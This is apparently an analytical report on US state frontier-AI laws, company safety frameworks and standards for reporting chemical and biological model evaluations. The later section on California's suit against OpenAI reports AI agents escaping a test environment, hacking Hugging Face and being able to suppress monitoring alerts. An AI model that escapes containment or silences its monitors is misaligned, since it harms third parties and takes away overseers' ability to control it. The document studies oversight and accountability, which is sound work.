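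Perault's constitutional argument also applies to large companies. American courts generally allow the government to require commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, but are more suspicious of laws that force a company to express an opinion. A federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online companies assess the risks their services pose to children, and another that social media companies report on how they moderate contentious material. Perault concludes that many AI proposals would fail for the same reason, since they require developers to speculate about future harm.

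The argument is weaker against some disclosures than others. The compute used in a finished training run and a model's score on a specified test are facts. A forecast of the next model's capabilities is closer to opinion, as is a judgment that its remaining risks are acceptable. A requirement to provide forecasts may be open to challenge even if the forecasts stay confidential. On Perault's reading of the children's safety case, the constitutional limits apply even when a company reports only to the government, so they could also constrain a mandatory version of the system Kolt and colleagues designed.

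## Published safety frameworks under state law in the United States

In September 2025, California made part of these proposals law. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow its own rules for handling catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have since adopted laws that take the same approach. None of the three states decides how much risk is acceptable or which tests a company must run, so the laws' effect depends on what companies promise and whether anyone notices when they break a promise.

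### What California took from its expert report

Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) responded with eight principles and the motto "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They took no position on any particular bill. They argued that the state should build on the industry's expertise but also needs independent ways to verify companies' safety claims.

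*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, explains why a state might begin with disclosure. Officials face an "evidence dilemma". If they regulate too early, they may entrench policies that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave people unprotected. Disclosure gives them evidence for the next law. Ziosi wrote the guide with a group that has ties to its subject. The group's leader, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California report, and since the work was done, one co-writer has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

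The legislature copied several of the report's principles into the findings at the start of SB 53. The report names whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing as the main instruments of transparency, but the matching finding in the act omits third-party evaluations. The report also favours legal protection for outsiders who test models, which the act does not provide. A company must describe its approach to using third parties, but it could apparently answer that it uses none. The act therefore leaves verification largely to employees and the attorney general.

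### Who has to publish

The full text of California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the original run and 3 × 10^25 in later training therefore exceeds the threshold, although neither stage would alone.

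Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework (a "frontier AI framework" in the act). A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must post basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the act's civil penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up with billions of dollars in investment and little revenue could train a very capable model without publishing a framework.

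Under the act, the framework only has to address catastrophic risks. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Helping a million separate fraudsters would fall outside this definition, regardless of the total stolen.

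These boundaries may change. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, considering whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered. This follows the California report's advice that thresholds should serve a stated goal and that officials should be able to replace them as technology changes.

### What a framework must contain

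The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics. Five concern the model: how the company sets and tests thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what mitigations it applies, how it reviews both before release or extensive internal use, how it uses third parties to check its work, and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The other five concern the organisation: which outside standards it draws on, how it protects unreleased model weights, how it responds to critical safety incidents, how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework, and when it will revise the document.

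The section that contains this list, available at Public.law as *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, sets no threshold of its own. A company can comply whether it would withhold a model at the first sign of danger or only if the danger were overwhelming. The reader learns each company's threshold, provided the company has defined it clearly.

A company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't require publication before the change takes effect. A company could drop a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 5 March and publish the revised framework on 30 March, too late for anyone to use it to influence the release. The company would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessments with the model, and any misleading claim about compliance would be illegal,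 but the published framework could be out of date for several weeks.

Companies may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the redacted text for five years. For example, a company that removes the names of the pathogens it used in a test could explain that it withheld a list of organisms because the list would show an attacker which ones its safeguards cover. Readers could then judge whether the reason makes sense but, as under Anthropic's proposal, could not check it against the redacted text. The act doesn't require the company to send the full version to the state.

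Only the attorney general can sue for breaches, and the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold and 0.005 percent for one with revenue of $20 billion. The act doesn't define how to count violations. A company that ran a model for 90 days without a safeguard it had promised might have committed one violation or 90.

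Failing to follow a framework is in one respect riskier for a company than making a false statement about it. The act excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The act has no matching excuse for failing to follow the framework, so an honest mistake can still be a violation, though the penalty would presumably be small.

### New York and Illinois

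New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law much closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that it replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with the $500 million revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for each later one.

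The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amending bill as introduced, repeats California's ten topics almost word for word. But it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, whereas California requires the company to describe how it "approaches" them. A lawyer could cite that difference to challenge a framework that consists of general aspirations.

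New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and large developers pay proportional shares of its cost. The office can adopt regulations, consider further reporting or publication requirements, and require companies to send it their frameworks. Its funding and powers address two of the weaknesses Kolt and colleagues identified in government recipients, a lack of resources and legal authority, although a budget doesn't guarantee that the office can hire people who understand the subject. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives confidential reports under SB 53, has no comparable power over the content of frameworks.

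Illinois governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed version of the bill from before final passage, delays the framework duty until January 2028 but otherwise follows California on coverage, the ten topics and redaction.

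| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who publishes a framework | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The same | The same |
| Start of the framework duty | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028, in the engrossed bill |
| Required level of description | How the company "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same topics | How it "approaches" the same topics |
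| Main addition to California's model | – | An office that can demand more by regulation | An annual independent audit |

The audit requirement is the largest departure from California's model. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as the first in US law. The engrossed bill also requires companies to publish their risk assessment summaries in a machine-readable format, which would let researchers compare many companies without copying figures by hand.

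### Who can do something with a framework

An attorney general can enforce a framework if it contains a promise specific enough to break and she can find out what the company did. For example, a company might promise to have outside virologists test every new model and to withhold any model that novices can use to pass a laboratory task more than 20 percent of the time. The company must publish a summary of the results and of the outsiders' involvement when it releases the model. If the summary reports a 25 percent pass rate, or doesn't mention virologists, she has a case without needing to question witnesses first.

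Employees can supply evidence that the company leaves out. SB 53 protects staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a substantial danger or a violation of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. Violations include failing to follow the framework. A safety engineer can therefore report that the company skipped a test it promised, which is easier to know and much easier to prove than that a model could kill 50 people. If the company punishes her and she shows that her report contributed, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

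That protection doesn't extend to contractors who run evaluations or engineers outside the safety team who see somebody disable a safeguard, because they are not covered employees, although other California whistleblower law may protect some of them. Large developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who complained and quarterly reports to officers and directors. The framework may be especially useful there, because a director can ask why the company is breaking its own rule long before a court does.

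Investors and business customers can also read frameworks to judge what liabilities or disruptions they might face. If a company promises to hold back any model that crosses a threshold, its future revenue depends partly on where that threshold lies, so an investor may press for a higher threshold instead of better safeguards. Disclosure to investors protects the public only when investors' interests coincide with the public's, for example because a catastrophe would also destroy the company.

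Researchers can compare companies and publish the result for readers who have no time to study a dozen frameworks. They have already tried.

### Grading the promises

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, graded twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify risks, analyse them, treat them and govern the process. For each company on each criterion, 780 pairs in all, they published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

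They took their standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On this view, a good framework starts with a risk tolerance, the maximum probability and severity of harm the company will accept. It then turns that tolerance into pairs of measurable conditions. For example, if a model raises novices' success at a dangerous task above 20 percent, the company's safeguards must stop at least 99.9 percent of attempts to misuse it for that task (the numbers are illustrative). The company should commit to pausing development or deployment whenever it can't meet the second condition.

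No company came close to this standard. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, and most scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

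Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. If w_i is the weight of criterion i and s_ij is company j's score on it, with weights that add up to 1, then

company j's score = Σ w_i × s_ij

peer ceiling = Σ w_i × (the highest s_ij of any company).

The peer ceiling is the overall score a company would get if it matched the best score among its peers on every criterion. Suppose two criteria have equal weight, and one company scores 80 and 0 while another scores 0 and 60. Their overall scores are 40 and 30, but the peer ceiling is 70. For the real frameworks, the peer ceiling was 54 percent, three times the median.

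| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The peer ceiling, the score a company would get by adopting the best practices found among its peers, is more useful to a legislator than the low scores. A company can't easily call a commitment impossible when a competitor has already made it, though it can reasonably object that nuclear power had decades to develop its practices. The gap between the ceiling and companies' actual scores is widest in governance, where companies can borrow established practices such as internal audit. In risk analysis, even the best practices add up to only 39 percent, probably because nobody yet knows how to meet some of the criteria. However, the peer ceiling shows only that each practice is feasible somewhere, and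 adopting all of them at once might cost far more than any company now spends.

The scores measure what companies wrote in their frameworks, and a company may test its models more carefully than a thin framework suggests, or ignore an excellent one. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that scoring involves judgment and that they graded whether commitments were present, not how good they were. Their benchmark comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, also a co-author of this study, so a critic could accept the individual scores and still reject the weighting. I would not read much into a difference of two or three points between companies. But a regulator can skip the total and use the published reasoning to look up what each company has promised about, say, stolen model weights.

 

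### Two versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

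Because both versions were public, a reader could see exactly how the promise had changed:

old rule: inadequate safeguards → pause

new rule: inadequate safeguards and a significant lead → pause.

The old condition depended on Anthropic's own models and safeguards, while the new one also depends on its rivals. If three developers are level and all adopt the new rule, none has to pause, even if all three have inadequate safeguards. The promise is therefore weakest when developers are closely matched, which is probably when they are most tempted to cut corners. Stelling and colleagues had warned two months earlier that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards fall across the industry.

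A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer pauses alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But each developer can make the same argument about the others, so it supports a rule that binds all of them more than it supports letting each decide. A legislator who had hoped voluntary pauses would make such a rule unnecessary could learn from the revision that the rule might be needed after all.

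The two documents could not show whether Anthropic had come close to pausing under the old rule, or how it would decide whether its lead was significant. An outsider can't measure that lead well without knowing what competitors have not yet released.

SB 53 was already in force. It requires a company to publish a justification for any material change to its framework under the act. Stelling and colleagues found that earlier revisions across the industry lacked such justifications, and argued that without them outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakening. But the act doesn't require anyone to consent to the change. A company might also try to keep its more ambitious commitments in a voluntary policy and publish a narrower framework for legal purposes. The act's definition of a framework is broad enough that a court might treat both documents as binding, but the company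 would have an argument that only the narrower one is.

### Would companies promise less?

Critics can object that the law rewards vague promises, as they can with Anthropic's proposal. In the grading study, most companies already used vague phrases such as "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development, and many left unclear who makes the final decision. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way to hold companies to account.

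The law can't have caused most of this vagueness, however, because companies wrote those frameworks before its penalties took effect. The penalties are also too small to make companies much vaguer. Suppose a specific promise raises the chance of a provable violation from 1 percent to 20 percent. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine rises by at most $190,000, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Lawyers may worry more about bad publicity, or about private plaintiffs who quote the framework in other lawsuits. The small fine is also a weakness in the law, because it gives a company little reason to keep a promise that would delay a profitable model by a month.

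New York partly addresses how detailed a framework must be by requiring detail and giving its office the power to make rules. California's attorney general could argue that an empty framework is not a "compliant document", but would have to persuade a court without a regulation defining how much detail is enough. Ziosi lists the level of detail among the choices that will shape the law for years.

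A company that must follow its framework may also weaken it when a commitment becomes inconvenient. SB 53 permits this and relies on embarrassment to limit it. Embarrassment works only if somebody reads the new version, understands the change and can penalize the company for it. Anthropic's revision suggests that a company will accept some criticism when it thinks the commercial stakes are high. A legal minimum would solve the problem more directly, because a company could not weaken its promises below that level.

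Redaction largely answers the objection about trade secrets, but the free-speech objection is harder to answer. Courts are warier of compelled opinions than of compelled facts, as Perault noted, and a threshold for catastrophic risk reflects a judgment about which dangers are realistic. California can reply that the company chooses its own threshold and that the public has an interest in knowing whether the company keeps its word. A court might also treat publishing a framework differently from following one. If it struck down only the duty to publish, the rest of SB 53 would survive because the law is severable, and California could still try to enforce the duty to write and follow a framework. The public would then lose access to the framework, and the attorney general would have to obtain it by investigation.

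### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after the company's models escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Office of the Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026), the suit also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations.

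Part of the case compares OpenAI's promises with its conduct, a comparison SB 53 was meant to enable. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. But CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and does not mention SB 53. Bonta may have chosen these claims because SB 53 provides only for civil penalties. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

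OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident. Bonta now uses those publications as evidence, citing OpenAI's report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. This shows that disclosure can reach someone with the power to act on it. Using the publications as evidence also gives other companies a reason to volunteer less information, which strengthens the case for making the most important disclosures compulsory.

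The court has not yet decided these allegations. The case also leaves the central mechanism of SB 53 untested, because a nuisance claim won't settle how specific a framework must be or what counts as breaking it. Stelling and colleagues noted before the act took effect that the meaning of a violation was legally unclear.

### California considers setting the standards itself

Two days after Bonta sued, Newsom recommended changing the law so that the state, rather than the companies, sets baseline standards. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also proposes that independent testers check compliance throughout training, development and deployment. Under the proposal, the state could order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

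Some of the other proposals would fill gaps in SB 53. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. That figure is much more specific than a description of a company's "approach" to a topic, and an official could compare it from one year to the next.

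State standards would answer the objection about vague promises, since a company couldn't satisfy a specific requirement by promising to consider it. But officials would need to know what a good standard looks like. The California report of 2025 relied on industry expertise partly because the science of evaluating AI was immature, and a year later it probably still is. A sensible compromise would be to start with practices that at least one company has already adopted, especially in governance, where the peer ceiling is highest.

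The recommendations are not yet law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). That account comes from the governor's office and quotes only supporters, so it gives little indication of how companies will respond in the legislature.

### Challenges in court and in Congress

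xAI has sued over AB 2013, California's training-data law, and a company could also use xAI's arguments against SB 53. But SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and names an official who can enforce their promises, so a ruling for xAI would encourage a challenge to SB 53 without deciding its outcome.

A state may also narrow its law before a court rules. xAI and the US Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a law based on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements.

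The larger threat to state laws is pre-emption, in which federal law overrides them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws and denied some broadband funding to states with "onerous" AI laws. In November 2026 the department announced a new Super Intelligence Task Force that takes over the earlier one's work, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The Federal Trade Commission has also sought comment on a policy statement under which federal regulation would implicitly override some state laws.

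None of these measures is a statute. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that neither the president nor the commission can pre-empt state law. Congress can, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, is the most important bill for safety frameworks. It covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations, the same compute threshold as the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois act.

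Industry groups argue for a single rule because companies operating nationwide can't easily follow fifty different ones. At a debate described by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association warned, like Perault, that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most. But the framework duty exempts those businesses and covers the same ten topics in all three states. The argument would be stronger if states began to set conflicting technical standards, which California's new recommendations might lead them to do.

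Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who wants companies there to publish safety protocols, accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he criticised a proposal to pre-empt state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". The events of 2026 support him. Within fourteen months of SB 53's enactment, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, OpenAI's agents hacked another company, and California proposed to rewrite its approach.

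On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the bill's pre-emption clause so that it would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, and it may be difficult to decide which law is more protective. If Congress required annual audits but let companies describe their frameworks in general terms, for example, New York's law would be stronger on detail and weaker on audits. A company would need to know whether a court would compare the two laws as a whole or clause by clause.

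## Evaluation results in model reports

A model report should give readers enough detail to judge whether the test results support the developer's claims about risk.

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) shows why that judgment can be difficult. xAI believed that, with its mitigations in place, the model "presents a low risk for malicious use and loss of control". One of its tests measured the model's willingness to help with serious crimes, and the company found that its mitigations could "curtail a majority of the risk". A biosecurity official would want to know how much risk was left. She would also want to know what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals, and a refusal test can't tell her that.

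### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish four summaries before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. They cover its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework. The developer can include them in a system card. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, requires the same four summaries, and Morrison Foerster describes the two states' reports as identical.

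A summary can arguably satisfy both laws while omitting nearly everything an expert needs. A developer could write only that it ran three biology benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and that the model stayed below its threshold on all of them. The reader wouldn't know how many questions there were, which safeguards were on, how uncertain the scores were, or how well people do on the same tests. New York requires detail in the safety framework but not in the test results. California encourages but doesn't require developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices in these reports.

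Both laws ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and these bans may cover some omissions. If a developer ran a test twice and published only the more reassuring result, an attorney general could argue that it had misled the public, but would first have to find out about the other run. New York's new office might reduce the problem by using its rule-making power to specify what a summary must contain.

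### STREAM's six groups of criteria

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) sets out what a model report would have to contain for an outsider to judge a test. The standard was written after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It applies to chemical and biological benchmarks and has 28 criteria in six groups. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies, but under the standard it is sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies all 28. The report itself has to include the information, even if the benchmark's creators have published it elsewhere, so that readers don't have to gather it from several papers.

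Under the criteria on threat relevance, the developer has to explain who might misuse the model, what they might try to make, and why the test is a good measure of the help they would need. In one of the standard's invented examples, a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 tries to make a dangerous biological agent, and laboratory technique is the main barrier. The developer should also give a sample question and state which scores would count as evidence for or against the dangerous ability. Without this information, a reader can't tell what a score means for safety. For example, a low score is reassuring if the test was easy, but on a very hard test it may only reflect the difficulty.

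Nine criteria cover how the developer or its contractors built and marked the test, including the number and format of the questions, the source of the answer key, and the graders' qualifications. Without these details, a reader can't tell how much of the score reflects knowledge rather than guessing or bad marking. Random guessing earns, on average, a quarter of the marks on a multiple-choice test with four options. An answer key that accepts only one unit of measurement will mark correct answers in other units as wrong. Some developers use another AI model to grade written answers, and researchers have found that such graders can favour models from their own family.

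Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, for example by rewording the prompts or giving it a search tool. Under STREAM, the developer reports its elicitation methods, which version of the model it tested, and which safeguards were active. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or poor testing. In another of the standard's invented examples, the same model averages 47.3 percent under standard conditions and 52.6 percent with extra software that helps it work through the tasks. It reaches 63.7 percent when it also gets more computing time and the testers keep the best of five attempts. A developer with a threshold of 60 percent could therefore report a score on either side of it. The highest figure may overstate the danger, though, because the testers pick the best attempt using an answer key, which an attacker wouldn't have.

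For performance, STREAM asks for the average score or another suitable statistic, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and any results under other conditions. A reader who sees only one score for each model can't tell whether a difference between two models is real or due to chance. McCaslin and colleagues also value the highest score, because a single dangerous answer could do harm even if most of the model's answers are poor.

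A score of 60 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same test. STREAM therefore has criteria for the baseline, which is usually the performance of human experts. The developer should report how many experts took part, their qualifications, how much time they had, and what motivated them to do well. Rushed or unmotivated experts do worse, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so the developer also benefits from a fair baseline. A developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison. Comparing a model only with earlier models is risky because each one can look like a small step from the last even as the models become dangerous.

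Under the criteria on interpretation, a developer has to explain how it got from the results to its conclusion about risk. It has to state what evidence would have changed that conclusion and whether it recorded this beforehand. It also has to forecast how the model's performance might improve, say how much time its staff had to consider the results, and describe any notable disagreements. Without these details, a reader can't rule out that the developer would have called the model safe regardless of the results.

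STREAM only covers the quality of the reporting. A developer can satisfy every criterion with a badly designed test, if it describes the test well enough for others to see the flaws, or with invented numbers. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, as a warning. A more detailed account from Volkswagen might not have exposed the manipulation, so someone had to be able to test the cars independently.

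### An example: 62 correct answers out of 100

Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 62 of 100 virology questions correctly in one run, and that human experts average 57 percent. It looks as if the model is better than the experts, but the result doesn't establish that. Write p for the observed score and n for the number of questions, and treat the questions as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. The usual approximate 95 percent interval for the model's success rate on that pool is

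p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.62 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/100) ≈ 0.62 ± 0.095,

or roughly 52 to 72 percent. The experts' 57 percent lies inside this range, so the model has neither clearly passed the baseline nor clearly missed it. The answer changes with details that a short summary would leave out.

| What changes | Result | 95% interval | Is the model better than the experts? |
|---|---|---|---|
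| Nothing | 62 of 100 | 52% to 72% | Unclear |
| Four times as many questions | 248 of 400 | 57.2% to 66.8% | Yes, but only just |
| Safeguards off | 78 of 100 | 70% to 86% | Yes |
| The experts' average is uncertain by 10 points either way | Model ahead by 5 points | From 9 points behind to 19 ahead | Unclear |

More questions narrow the confidence interval. Running the same 100 questions four times would not narrow it as much, because repeated runs average out the randomness in the model's answers but not the luck in the choice of questions. A report therefore needs to give both the number of questions and the number of runs.

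For the row on safeguards, suppose the model refused 20 of the 100 questions and the grader marked the refusals wrong. It got 62 of the 80 it attempted right, or 77.5 percent. If it would do equally well on the other 20 without its safeguards, its score would rise to about 78 percent. The published 62 percent describes what an ordinary user would get, but an official worried about someone who has bypassed the safeguards needs the higher figure. Safeguards don't always lower scores. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI report in which the model scored higher with safeguards on two tests, possibly because the training that removes refusals can also damage a model's abilities. They recommend testing with and without safeguards.

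The experts' average is also an estimate. In one STREAM example, the average of fifteen experts has a margin of about 10 points either side. If the errors are independent, the margin on the difference between model and experts is √(9.5² + 10²), or about 14 points. Asking the model unlimited questions would only reduce this to about 10 points. To reduce it further, the developer would have to recruit more experts.

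The same uncertainty can make a safety framework harder to enforce. In the earlier laboratory example, novices passed 25 percent of the time and the company's threshold was 20 percent. If only 40 novices took part, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 38 percent. The company could argue that the true rate may be below its threshold, which would weaken an attorney general's case.

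A framework can prevent this dispute by stating in advance how the company will treat uncertainty. Small tests give wide intervals, which help the company if it may release a model unless the whole interval lies above the threshold, but hurt it if the whole interval must lie below. With a threshold of 57 percent, the stricter rule would allow release at a score of up to 47 percent on a test of 100 questions, or up to 52 percent on a test of 400. The company would have a commercial reason to run the larger test.

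A clear benchmark result may not establish how dangerous a model is. Human uplift studies come closer by comparing how well people do a difficult task when they have AI help with how well others do it without. But researchers have to use harmless substitutes for dangerous agents, and a study before release may last days, while a real attempt could take months. STREAM offers only preliminary guidance on reporting these studies.

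According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. McCaslin and colleagues are more optimistic, because they accept that a low score on an easy test can be strong evidence that a capability is absent. Their position seems reasonable for the model as the developer tested it, but it is less convincing as a prediction of what users will get from the model after a year of better prompts and tools. A claim of low risk should therefore specify the conditions it covers.

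### How three model reports compared

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. The reports, OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed available. All three came out before the standard, so the companies could not have followed it.

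For most of the tests, two of the three analysts graded the reporting independently, but only one did the first grading of the Gemini report. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and sent their findings to the companies' safety teams for comment. The analysts had all helped write STREAM, so they knew its criteria well but were not neutral about the value of those criteria.

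Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, eight were fully satisfied by at least one report, another eight were only partly satisfied even in the best reporting, and seven were not met by any report. The reporting on individual tests satisfied fewer criteria. OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. The highest count for any test was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's.

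As with the safety frameworks that SaferAI graded, the companies could improve their reports a good deal by copying one another. All three used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but left out the human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but no labelled intervals. A reader needs both to do the calculation above.

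None of the reports included an example question or a full account of elicitation, and none specified concretely which results would have changed its conclusions. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but Reed and colleagues wanted it to explain how the results would combine into a higher or lower risk rating. They acknowledged that a company may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. It could still publish an example set of results that would worry it, without binding itself to a formula.

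Missing details changed what readers could conclude. Google DeepMind's comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models showed a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, so the modest improvement had brought it to about expert level. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test.

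The o3 report made progress look slower than it was. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59 percent. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, later tested both models on its recommended version, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent. SecureBio published this recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have cited it, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier format might hide a difference between the models. It did clearly explain a change of format for the test of laboratory protocols.

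Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues point out that readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. One sample question, with the dangerous parts removed, would have helped. The test was also imprecise, because on 33 questions a score near the middle of the range has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either side. Only a longer test would have reduced that margin.

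These results come from three unusually detailed reports published in one season, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time. Other fields may have different gaps. The November edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a system card whose cyber tests included 23 private hacking challenges and simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. The developer reported the model's tools, the baselines and the measures of success, which would meet much of STREAM's criteria on elicitation and performance. But with only 23 challenges, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, so a new model that solves three more than the last one may have done so by chance.

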